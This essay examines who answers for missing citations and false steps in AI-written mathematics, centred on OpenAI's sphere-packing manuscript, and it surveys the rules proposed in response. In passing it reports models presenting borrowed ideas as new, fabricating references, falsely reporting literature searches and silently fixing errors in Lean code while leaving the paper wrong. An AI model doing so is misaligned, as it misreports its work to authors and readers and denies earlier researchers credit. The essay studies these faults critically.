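| Knowing | Somebody knew that the idea came from the paper and published without crediting it | Yes |
| Reckless | Somebody knew the model might reproduce other people's ideas and did not care whether it had | Yes |
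| Careless | Somebody meant to credit earlier work but searched badly | No |

Miller's accusation that OpenAI acted "in a deliberate way" belongs in the first row, and nobody has published evidence for it. Miller did not need to allege intent, because an investigator only has to prove recklessness.

HHS defines recklessness more narrowly than NSF does. HHS defines it as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It first proposed "without proper caution despite a known risk", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*. The change narrowed the definition, because a person can be incautious without being indifferent. Under the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Assessing Intent in Research Misconduct Investigations* (2021), a lack of proper caution can be enough "even if the subject did not fully realize the risk", and investigators compare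 the person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

A reasonable person preparing a major paper on sphere packing would probably have searched for earlier uses of the Mellin transform, and the 2016 paper was the first Google result. If nobody at OpenAI searched, that might count as reckless under NSF's guidance. Under HHS's definition, an investigator would also need to show that somebody knew of the risk and did not care.

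In an old case that NSF (2021) has put online, a researcher's grant proposals contained text and mathematical formulas copied from other authors. The university found "unacceptable negligence" and concluded that this amounted to misconduct. The researcher answered that plagiarism requires deliberate intent. Under today's rules both were wrong, because a finding of misconduct requires at least recklessness, which is more than negligence but less than deliberate intent.

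To decide which row of the table applies, an investigator would want to see:

- the instructions that staff gave the model about references
- earlier drafts of the chapter, in case somebody removed a citation
- staff messages about the literature
- the original reasoning trace
- any record of a sphere-packing specialist reading the manuscript before publication.

OpenAI had the original traces when it published *How the Ideas Came Together*. In an HHS case, an accused researcher's refusal to hand over relevant records they claim to have is evidence of misconduct. OpenAI is not in such a case and may have commercial reasons for keeping the traces private, so outsiders cannot infer much from the fact that it withheld them. University researchers have more reason to be careful, and the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* tells them to keep copies of all their chat logs in case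 someone questions their work.

### Repeating a fault after a warning

Critics had given OpenAI at least two relevant warnings before August 2026. In October 2025, Thomas Bloom publicly corrected Kevin Weil's claim about the Erdős problems. A closer parallel to the sphere-packing case came in May 2026, ten weeks before the August release, when OpenAI itself published Melanie Matchett Wood's criticism of the references in the unit-distance manuscript.

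OpenAI as a company therefore knew of the risk. But HHS would ask what one person knew, and the people who prepared the sphere-packing chapter may not have read Wood's comments. So a weakness of applying a rule for individuals to a company is that a large company could ignore a warning without any one employee being reckless.

A warning also does not show that the person who received it was indifferent. Suppose two authors know the risk. One asks two specialists to look for earlier uses of each important step, and the specialists miss a paper. The other publishes without looking, and only that author is reckless. OpenAI's manuscripts contain some evidence of effort, since they credit Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom's theorems and cite the 2020 conjecture about the sphere-packing rate, but the paper they omit was very easy to find.

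The argument for recklessness is stronger for the October release, which came nine weeks after Miller's note. By then the Office of Research Integrity had also advised researchers to determine whether ideas they got from generative AI came from someone else's work and, if so, to cite it. The guidance does not apply to OpenAI's mathematics, but it shows that research officials now regard uncredited ideas in AI output as a known risk. If OpenAI published the October manuscripts without any new search for the sources of their main ideas, it would be fair to call that indifference. If it did search and still missed sources, that would be a reason not to rely on the same search method again.

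### Unconscious borrowing by people and models

People also reproduce other people's ideas without realising it, because a forgotten memory can return and seem like a new idea. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of people take turns naming examples of a category. They later asked each person to recall their own examples and to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. People gave someone else's example about 3% to 9% of the time. A mathematician who did this with a proof idea would have made an honest error, not committed misconduct.

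Google DeepMind's phrase "subconscious plagiarism" applies the same idea to language models, which can also reproduce content without its source. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects that AI may increase unintentional plagiarism, and a rule that depends on intent will catch little of it.

The comparison is much weaker as an excuse for a company. Brown and Murphy could recognise a borrowed answer because they had a record of everything the group had said. Mathematicians have no complete record of what they have read and heard, so they cannot check a new idea against one. A company that keeps its model's training data has such a record, as Brown and Murphy did, although it may be hard to search for an idea.

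A person with cryptomnesia mistakes a memory for a new idea. But the employees who prepare an AI-written paper know that they did not think of the argument and that it came from a system trained on a large part of the mathematical literature, so they have less reason than a human author to assume that it is original.

A mathematician who is shown a forgotten paper may remember reading it. But if someone asks a model whether it took a step in a proof from that paper, the model can give a convincing yes or no without any record of where the step came from.

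### Why copyright does not settle it

Copyright law is stricter about unconscious copying. In 1976 a US court held that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", even though it accepted that he had copied the song subconsciously. But that case was about a melody, which copyright protects.

Copyright does not protect a method of proof. The US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, excludes "mathematical concepts as such". Cohn and Miller may hold copyright in the sentences of their paper, but not in the idea of applying the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions. The similarity Miller noticed between the passages is weak evidence of borrowing and would also be a poor basis for a copyright claim.

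Plagiarism and copyright infringement can each occur without the other. Presenting a proof by Gauss as one's own is plagiarism, although the copyright expired long ago. Reposting an entire recent paper may infringe copyright even with the author's name at the top. Courts may decide whether companies can lawfully copy papers to train their models, but their rulings will not determine whether a manuscript should have cited one of those papers.

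### The standards for human mathematicians

OpenAI told Scientific American that it was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". Francesco Fournier-Facio told the magazine that because OpenAI now takes part in high-level research, "they should be held to the same academic standards that we are".

By those standards the omission is an ordinary fault. When someone points it out, authors thank them and post a revised version. People do not usually call this misconduct, and calling every missing reference misconduct would make the word less useful for serious cases.

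Miller argues that authors have to accept embarrassment along with recognition. An academic who announces a stunning result while plagiarising less important details, Miller says, gets credit for the result and blame for the plagiarism, and the two "come together as a package". Miller also pointed readers to an essay in The Atlantic about what would happen if people held ChatGPT to the same standard as Claudine Gay. Critics accused Gay, then president of Harvard, of plagiarism in December 2023. A review found inadequate citation but no research misconduct, and Gay requested corrections. More accusations followed, and she resigned in January 2024, when she was also under pressure over her testimony to Congress about antisemitism. Her case suggests that citation faults can seriously harm a person's career even when they do not amount to misconduct and the person has corrected them.

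Correction is a good remedy, but someone has to respond to the complaint. OpenAI withdrew three faulty October manuscripts within a day, but Miller had heard nothing nearly two weeks after writing about the missing reference. Human mathematicians usually put an email address on their papers, though they can also be slow to reply.

### Where a complaint could go

A university that takes federal health research money must maintain written procedures for handling misconduct allegations. It must respond to every allegation it is responsible for handling, keep people with unresolved conflicts of interest off the investigation, and protect good-faith complainants from retaliation. If NSF funded the research, a complainant can also go to NSF's inspector general. If the paper is in a journal, the editor can demand an explanation.

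Miller could not use any of these routes, because OpenAI published the manuscripts itself and does not appear to have used federal money. A company may have no body that can hear such a complaint, and Miller did not find one at OpenAI.

HHS counts industrial laboratories as institutions if they apply for its research money, and requires them to have the same misconduct procedures as a university. But those procedures have to cover only the research connected with that money. A company can choose to investigate other complaints under its own rules, although its investigators would be judging work that their employer uses to advertise its products.

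Miller could make the accusation only on a personal web page and in a magazine interview. Neither gave Miller access to the drafts or the reasoning traces, or required anyone at OpenAI to answer. This is also bad for the people Miller accused. When a university clears a researcher of misconduct, HHS requires it to make reasonable efforts, on request, to restore the researcher's reputation. The OpenAI employees who worked on the sphere-packing paper have no comparable way to clear their names.

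## Who should answer for a missing source or a faulty step?

Even without misconduct, somebody has to add the missing reference or repair the false step, explain how the fault got into the paper and try to prevent the next one. The six candidates for an AI-written proof are the model, the person who prompted it, the people who prepared and signed the manuscript, the company that built the model, the staff who publicised the result, and the journal or repository that distributed it. It is fairest to blame someone who could have known about the fault, could have prevented it with reasonable effort and stood to gain from publishing. Blame also achieves little unless others can sanction whoever receives it.

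OpenAI has accepted responsibility for the correctness of the proofs it released in August. This does not cover attribution, because the company could keep the promise by providing a Lean proof of every theorem without citing any earlier paper.

### The model

The model may have trained on the missing paper and on far more of the literature than any person could read, so in one way it is the best-informed candidate for responsibility. It can also avoid some faults. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, a model fabricated far fewer references when its instructions changed, but people wrote those instructions. A model also gains nothing from a famous theorem, and nobody can fire it or fine it.

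The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. It also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences, because it is not a legal entity. COPE makes the human authors fully responsible for the manuscript, including any part a tool produced. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) that most publishers follow this position.

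A company can retrain a model that omits its sources, and the next version may do better. Retraining is a repair, like replacing a faulty brake, and the company decides whether to do it.

### Can a model be an author anyway?

An author normally both thinks of an argument and answers for it afterwards. COPE's reasoning shows that a model cannot answer for a paper, but does not settle whether the model deserves credit for the argument.

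The Leiden Declaration, by Alper and colleagues, makes human authors solely responsible for correctness and citations. It also says that credit should not go to automated systems. More than 4,400 people have signed it.

Timothy Gowers attended the workshop that led to the Leiden Declaration but did not sign it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI that reads the literature on its own, solves the problems it finds and proves the solutions in Lean. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers already thinks no human should get credit for solving the unit-distance problem. He suggests that people might get used to theorems without owners, much as they accept that most stars have no name.

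This argument works better for correctness than for sources. In Gowers's imagined future, Lean would settle whether a proof was right, but not whether the AI had taken the main idea from somebody's paper, so a person would still have something to answer for. Gowers does favour trying to credit the ideas that an AI may have used. In the longer term, he expects ownership of results to matter less and thinks models may become better at revealing their sources.

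Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the declaration's authors, replied in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026). He reports that both Gowers and Thomas Hales pointed to the unit-distance disproof as a result whose legitimate author is an AI. Gowers makes a weaker claim in the post itself. He says that no human should have the credit, which is compatible with the disproof having no author.

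Harris argues that communities decide who counts as an author according to their values, so logic cannot settle the question. Experimental physicists have had to make such decisions openly. In 1988, the team behind a detector at Stanford's linear accelerator decided to list every physicist in the collaboration as an author of its physics papers, and to include the engineers on the first one. In 1994, a team at Fermilab required authors to spend twelve hours a week on work related to the experiment.

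Harris's own test for authorship is intention. If falling blocks happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody would call the blocks its author. On responsibility, Harris cites the gas leak from a Union Carbide tank at Bhopal in India. Courts spent decades deciding who should pay for the deaths and injuries, and no one proposed blaming the tank.

The Bhopal comparison is convincing about blame but less so about credit, because the tank did nothing admirable, while a model that proves hundreds of theorems has done what would earn a person a great reputation. The falling blocks are also a poor match for such a model, since they succeed once by luck. However, the dispute between Harris and Gowers is mostly about credit, and Gowers does not suggest blaming the model. If OpenAI had printed "Astra" as the author of the sphere-packing manuscript, Stephen Miller would still have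 had nobody to write to about the missing reference.

### The person who writes the prompt

Someone who types a single instruction may not understand any of the proof they get back. An AI may even write the instruction. A reader commented under Fortnow's post that, according to OpenAI's unit-distance paper, an AI had generated the prompt.

Fortnow imagines a professor and a student who write a paper together by email, each apparently doing half the work. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the author list, although it would feel strange for the professor to be the sole author. By the same reasoning, a person who only passed on a prompt deserves little credit for the proof.

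But that person may still deserve blame. Anyone who prompts a model knows that a machine wrote the argument, can ask for a literature search with almost no effort, and can choose not to publish. The *AI Policy* of John Benjamins, a publisher of books and journals on language, makes the user of a tool responsible for understanding its limitations and checking that it suits the task. Under that policy, improper attribution remains unethical even if the author discloses the use of AI.

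Inside a company, the person who prompts the model may have no say over publication. When the Computational Complexity blog named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted the model and checked its unit-distance proof, Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that the blog should not single out the people at the end of the process. Fortnow agreed. The objection is fair when it comes to credit, because many people built the model, but it is less persuasive when it comes to checking references, because the people at the end of the process see the manuscript before everyone else.

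### The people who prepare and sign the paper

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, sets out the usual rule in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for the paper's contents.

People who meet this standard are well placed to catch both kinds of fault, because they can see which steps matter, search for earlier uses of them and send the draft to a specialist. They also gain from publication, and colleagues, employers and journals can respond if they are careless. A quick search would have been enough for the sphere-packing manuscript but not for the unit-distance paper, so whoever signs can't reasonably be expected to find every source. Alper and colleagues ask authors to make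 a proactive effort to attribute ideas, because the tools do this badly, and to state explicitly in the paper where they could not do so satisfactorily.

The meaning of a signature is less clear when the signer does not understand the proof. The philosopher Markus Pantsar considered this in *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, when the best systems were still solving olympiad problems. Pantsar concluded that a paper needs a human author to be accountable for it, even if that person contributed almost nothing, and that accountability might become the author's main role. The author would also explain the paper when readers asked.

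An author who does not understand the argument cannot do that last part well. Such an author can pass on a complaint or withdraw the paper, but cannot tell Miller whether a step is routine or came from the 2016 article. Naming a human author helps readers only if that person can get an answer from somebody. The advisory group therefore says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the normal way, but if nobody does, it gives the company a set of duties, including the literature search.

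### The company

OpenAI signs as a company because it thinks human names would misrepresent who did the work, and indeed nobody on its staff thought of the arguments. In its October announcement, OpenAI did not repeat its August promise about correctness, but it committed to improving the citations in future releases, which suggests that it regards citations as part of its job.

Fortnow compares the company byline with the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" under the title but lists nearly three thousand people at the end. Fortnow thinks that if OpenAI publishes formally, it should likewise name everyone who worked on the model and at least one corresponding author to deal with legal matters. A paper can use a group byline and still identify the people behind it. A physicist with a complaint about the Higgs paper could ask any of the people it lists,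 but Miller could not find a contact address.

Some publishers would not accept the company byline. In *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026), Harris quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes leading computer science journals. The rules require every author to be an identifiable human who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for everything in the work. The association does not currently permit collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people before it could publish its results on circuits or quantum games there. If the contribution rule is read strictly, an AI-written proof might have no eligible author, although someone who helped choose the problem or draft the paper could perhaps qualify.

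The company has more relevant knowledge than any other human candidate because it holds the training data, the prompts and the reasoning traces, and had received warnings about attribution before August. It could also have its model spend another hour on each result looking for earlier uses of the main ideas, which would be a small expense by its standards. The advisory group says that companies should do this work instead of leaving it to mathematicians afterwards. Even if a model reached an idea independently, the company should cite the paper that introduced it. A model's inability to meet human standards of attribution does not excuse a company from doing the best it can.

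A missing reference in a company's paper can also do more damage than its authors intend. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians normally cite the works they use directly, but not the works those build on. Later papers that use the new sphere-packing bound will mostly cite OpenAI. Readers can follow those citations back to Cohn and Miller only if OpenAI's paper mentions them. Bachman wants model developers to fix missing citations, but expects credit for human proofs to decline even if they do.

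OpenAI also benefits most, since it uses the proofs as evidence of what its systems can do. But it is hard to sanction. A company cannot lose a degree or a university post, and Alper and colleagues note that the mathematical community has no recognised role in corporate decisions. Mathematicians can still withhold their help. In the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It complained that the company had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's opening request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models.

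A boycott could hurt OpenAI, because it relied on outside mathematicians to check and explain the unit-distance proof. But a boycott is a blunt response to a missing citation, and it would leave fewer people to find the next one. Public criticism may work better. Gowers observes that when mathematicians say a model can do one thing but not another, companies tend to treat this as a challenge. If so, repeatedly pointing out that a model proves theorems without crediting its sources could help. OpenAI did consult the advisory group before the October release, so it at least wants mathematicians to think it is listening.

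### The publicity staff

People who write announcements are rarely to blame for gaps in the bibliography. They are more likely to be at fault for a claim that the paper does not support, such as the "no progress" claim in August, which its writers could have checked by asking one group theorist.

In Scientific American, Francesco Fournier-Facio blamed the publicity staff for that claim, not the mathematicians who prepared the paper. This is too generous to the mathematicians if they saw the announcement before it went out, because they knew about the 2016 and 2019 theorems. His explanation also does not fit the mistaken announcement about the ten Erdős problems, which came from Kevin Weil, the vice-president for science.

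It makes sense for the person with the authority to approve a company's announcement to answer for any misleading claims in it, since outsiders can't know which employee wrote them.

### Journals and repositories

A journal editor can demand an explanation from the authors, print a correction or retract the paper. But a referee sees only the manuscript, not the reasoning trace or the training data. Most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues tracked survived peer review, and a missing reference is harder to spot than a fabricated one.

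The August and October manuscripts did not appear in a journal. Dahlgren argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that arXiv's efforts to keep out poor AI-generated text force companies to announce their findings through other channels. OpenAI put the October manuscripts in its own GitHub repository. This let it withdraw faulty manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch reported, but it also means that OpenAI decides whether to change the record when it is accused of a fault.

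A repository that accepts hundreds of papers a day can answer for how it handles complaints, meaning whether it keeps earlier versions, shows what changed and lets critics attach comments to a paper. It accepts too many papers to reasonably answer for their contents.

### Does learning create a responsibility gap?

Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human to know the earlier results missing from the unit-distance manuscript and not credit them. The model may well have been trained on those results, but it is not a professional, and the professionals who prepared the paper may not have known about them.

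The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if that person knew how it would behave and could control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually meet both conditions. But a learning machine develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias argued that blaming either of them is then unfair and that the machine cannot bear the blame itself, so nobody is responsible.

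Critics have attacked the argument at different points. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), replied that people have many ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new technology. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), argued that some harms are nobody's fault, and that when somebody is at fault, the blame falls indirectly on people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), accepted that there is a problem but divided it into parts. They distinguished being to blame for a harm from having to explain it or prevent the next one.

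The critics are right about the sphere-packing omission. OpenAI had good reason to expect that some important step in some manuscript would lack its source, because Wood had pointed out the same fault in May. It should therefore have had people look for missing sources, even though nobody could have predicted that Astra would use the Mellin transform without citing the 2016 paper.

Matthias's argument is also strongest for machines that act before anyone can step in. A proof harms nobody's reputation until a person publishes it, and only the publisher sets a deadline. The same applies to false steps. OpenAI could have held back the October manuscripts that lacked a Lean proof until they had one or a specialist had read them.

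In other cases, it is harder to assign blame. A careful author could have searched for the 1981 answer to Erdős Problem 1089 and missed it, and even Henry Yuen could not say whether the decisive step in Astra's quantum proof was new. If the source of that step later turns up in another field, nobody may be to blame for missing it, but somebody would still have to correct the paper.

Matthias's point is strongest when applied to explanation. A human author who omits a paper can usually say whether they had read it. Google DeepMind's team had Aletheia's logs for Problem 1089 and still could not establish where the argument came from. A company can accept the blame and add the reference, yet never be able to tell the earlier author what happened.

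### Less credit, same blame

In 2023 the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues described a second problem in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*. People usually need skill or effort to earn credit for a good result, but they can earn blame for a bad one just by being careless. Someone who gets an excellent text from a model with little work cannot claim much credit for it, but can still deserve blame for publishing it unchecked if it contains plagiarism or a falsehood.

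A model wrote Kevin Barreto's proof for Problem 333, so even a new solution would have brought him less admiration than one found by hand. But when the problem turned out to have a published solution, Barreto still had to admit the mistake. Gowers would reduce the credit further. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works out how to explain the solution to mathematicians, he expects the second to get most of the credit.

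The asymmetry does not make COPE's rule unfair, because a user can avoid the blame by checking the text, describing it as unchecked, or leaving it unpublished. But the asymmetry gives careful academics less reason to sign AI-written proofs, since they take on the full risk for a fraction of the usual reward. People who worry less about the risk will be more willing to sign.

OpenAI's employees took only part of the responsibility, and the company got plenty of credit. One of the Leiden authors saw it differently, telling Harris that it was "very clever and extremely political" of the employees to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. But OpenAI, unlike a user who types a prompt, built the model, and every theorem that Astra proves adds to the company's reputation. OpenAI gains from the results while other people find the missing sources, often without pay.

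A commenter on Harris's post proposed that whoever takes the credit for the good parts of a publication should take the blame for the bad parts. Miller's demand that recognition and embarrassment come together is the same idea. This rule gives a sensible answer for OpenAI but a poor one for an amateur who claims no credit and posts hundreds of unchecked proofs, so it needs to account for carelessness too.

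### One fault, three publishers

Suppose a model writes a new proof about sphere packing. The proof applies the Mellin transform to Cohn–Elkies functions without citing the 2016 paper, and a sign error makes one of its lemmas false. The table shows who is responsible for each fault, depending on who publishes the proof.

| Publisher | Missing reference | False lemma | Who else has something to answer for |
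|---|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | The company, with a named employee in charge | The company | Whoever approved the announcement, if it misleads |
| An academic using a commercial model | The academic | The academic | The company, for anything its product misreports |
| An amateur using a chatbot | The amateur, for not doing a simple search | The amateur, if the post says the proof is correct | The company, for repeated false claims by its chatbot; any expert who vouches for the proof |

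The company chose to publish, has the records and gains the most, so it answers for both faults even if no single employee was careless. It should still name a person for each manuscript who organised the literature search and can examine the reasoning trace when a complaint arrives. That person need not have thought of the proof. An employee who only ran the model has no special duty. If the company publishes before anyone has checked the lemma, it can use a label to warn readers not to rely on the lemma, but it still has to repair it.

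**The academic**, as a specialist in sphere packing, can recognise that the Mellin step is important and look it up. The academic also decides whether to publish and lists the paper on a CV. Fortnow argues that once a company has released a model, the model is a tool and its makers need not be co-authors, though the researcher should disclose what the model did. It would be inconsistent to deny the company authorship and then blame it for missing sources.

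The academic could ask a model to translate the proof into Lean, but this would not be enough to deal with the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues showed that a model may fix the error in the code without saying so and leave the paper uncorrected. The academic therefore has to compare the two versions. If the academic cannot find the origin of a clever step after a proper search, the academic should state this in the paper.

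The company remains responsible for what the academic cannot see. It should answer for its product falsely reporting a literature search, and for any use of another customer's private conversations without permission. Customers currently have little protection against such use because whether a researcher can safely use these tools on unpublished work "depends on believing the lab", as The Next Web (TNW) put it.

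**The amateur.** An amateur may not know what a Fourier transform is, so they can't reasonably be expected to notice the sign error. They can still search for the main methods by name, as Miller did, and cite what they find. They are mainly responsible for what they claim. An amateur who posts a proof with a false lemma has described it honestly if they said "A chatbot produced this, and I can't tell whether it is right or new", but not if they said "I have solved the problem". Even with the honest label, someone who keeps posting proofs that specialists have to refute is careless, because each proof takes up an expert's time.

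The chatbot's maker cannot check every conversation and should not have to answer for one bad proof. But it can measure how often its product presents a published idea as new or calls a broken proof complete, and change the product. It should answer for a high rate of these errors that it knew about and did nothing to reduce.

A specialist who later corrects the lemma, adds the reference and publishes the proof as a paper takes over responsibility for both. The paper should also say who posted the original proof and which model wrote it.

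## What rules for disclosure and checking have been proposed, and would they work?

By November 2026, mathematicians, publishers and OpenAI had all proposed rules for AI-written mathematics. Most call for authors to disclose how they used AI and to search harder for sources. Few carry a penalty, and those penalties apply only to people who submit work to a journal, a conference or arXiv. OpenAI put its October manuscripts in its own repository, so none of those penalties could apply to it.

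### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University's Lorentz Center to discuss how machines were changing mathematical research. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI in the group, told *Scientific American* that the 11-page text had required an unusual amount of debate for its length.

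The declaration asks individual mathematicians to add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers, covering proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. It also asks them to search actively for the sources that made a result possible, and to say so in the paper when they cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily. To help referees, they should give precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

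Under the proposed rules, mathematical societies and funders should insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, with press releases and blog posts only as support. They might also require a human-written description of an AI's central arguments, or an outside review before submission. Companies have one general duty, to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues.

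The peer-review rule is meant to address the practice of announcing results long before publishing them in a peer-reviewed journal. Jim Portegies, who led the project, gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three competition problems in 2024. The company published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later.

Nobody who breaks these rules faces a penalty. The declaration relies on indirect pressure, such as a request that funders consider its values when assessing projects with industrial partners. Four institutions, none of them an AI company, have endorsed it: the International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and a computer-aided reasoning institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Carnegie Mellon institute called the recommendations "intentionally modest", which is fair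 for the rules on individuals but less so for the call to regulate the AI industry.

Michael Harris, one of the sixteen, explained the motive in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). Mathematicians worried that company publicity, repeated uncritically in the press, was distorting the public's idea of what mathematics is for. The declaration's best-known critic is Timothy Gowers, who disagrees with it about authorship. In practice, the declaration, published on 2 June, did not prevent the missing source in the sphere-packing manuscript, which was part of OpenAI's August release.

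### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists released a joint letter at mathandai.org. One of them, Terence Tao, also posted it on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Tao regretted that the signatories had not consulted other mathematicians first, as the Leiden group had, but they thought the matter was too urgent to wait.

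The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something new. Mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution until students could learn it. If AI companies treat problems as a benchmark, they can produce solutions quickly without that understanding. The medallists write that companies often announce results in a rush, which leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They consider this a "severe" problem of attribution and plagiarism.

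The letter contains no rules and names no company. It gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week and led OpenAI to approach several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board.

### The advisory group's requests

The mathematicians OpenAI approached preferred to form their own group, and the company agreed. AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine unpaid members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Gowers joined, although he had signed neither the declaration nor the letter. Melanie Matchett Wood, who had criticised the references in the unit-distance manuscript, also joined. She told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026) that the group would advise any AI company that needed it.

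Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and joined the group, defended its independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). No company pays the members or takes part in their conversations, and they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. These terms address the suspicion that OpenAI controls the group, but OpenAI did set the group's first task, and confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge the advice.

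That task was urgent because OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not publish the solutions. An announcement like this leaves people working on an open problem wondering whether somebody has already solved it. The advisory group asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do, received over 600 replies and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September.

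If a mathematician fully understands a result, the usual customs apply. For a result that nobody yet understands, the group asks the company to do the following before or at release:

- Search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof, and cite the papers that introduced them.
- Rewrite the model's output as a readable paper with precise statements.
- Deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier, a record of changes and preferably a place for comments.
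- Publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- Provide a Lean proof as far as possible, or state clearly how much of the paper a computer has checked.
- Explain how the company chose the problem and, for a large release, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding the results, and wants existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money, so that neither the companies nor the group controls it. The group has no power to enforce any of this.

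### How much OpenAI did

OpenAI made the October release one week after the group published its requests, and met some of them.

| Request | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Neutral repository | Used its own GitHub repository |
| Prompts and reasoning summaries | Published them for 10 of the 372 problems |
| Number of failures | Disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Lean proofs | Supplied some Lean code for fewer than half of the manuscripts |
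| Literature search | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Money for understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The difficulty of complying explains only some of the gaps. A week is a short time to check 722 bibliographies, but OpenAI already had the prompts and could have published them with almost no effort. A neutral repository was harder to arrange. The most obvious one, arXiv, requires authors to take responsibility for what they post, and OpenAI's staff had not written these proofs and could not have read them all closely.

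On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a non-profit research funder, launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026), and Anthropic is the other partner. The money will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). This is closer to what the group asked for than workshops run by OpenAI would have been.

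OpenAI tried a different kind of release on 26 October, when it announced just three results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematics result includes the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organised groups to understand each result and advised on how to release it. They recommended a different approach for each.

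Bringing in specialists before publication is an improvement, because they are the people most likely to recognise a step taken from earlier work. But OpenAI still chooses the shepherds and decides whether to follow their advice. OpenAI also described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". That is a useful warning to readers, but it could become an excuse for leaving the bibliography to others, which the advisory group had specifically asked companies not to do.

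### Rules with penalties

Since January 2023, arXiv has required authors to report significant use of language models, barred them from listing the models as authors, and held them responsible for any plagiarism or incorrect references in the text the models produce. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. Evidence of this includes invented references and comments that the model addressed to its user. Offenders cannot post for a year, and after that arXiv accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

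Journals mostly rely on disclosure. Springer Nature, whose journals include *Inventiones Mathematicae*, tells authors to document their use of language models in the methods section or another suitable place, but exempts copy-editing. Elsevier, which publishes *Advances in Mathematics*, asks for a separate statement. An editor who discovers a breach can reject the paper or, after publication, correct or retract it. In November 2025, the organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went further and said they would reject without review any paper that hid extensive use of a language model or contained invented references.

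A one-year ban is severe enough to make people check their bibliographies, but moderators need to be sure before imposing it. If they relied on software like the version used in İlter's first audit, which misread PDF files, they would ban many innocent authors.

Under the ban, an author can lose access to arXiv for including an invented reference but not for omitting a real one, so someone unsure about a citation is safest deleting it. That would leave earlier mathematicians with less credit than before.

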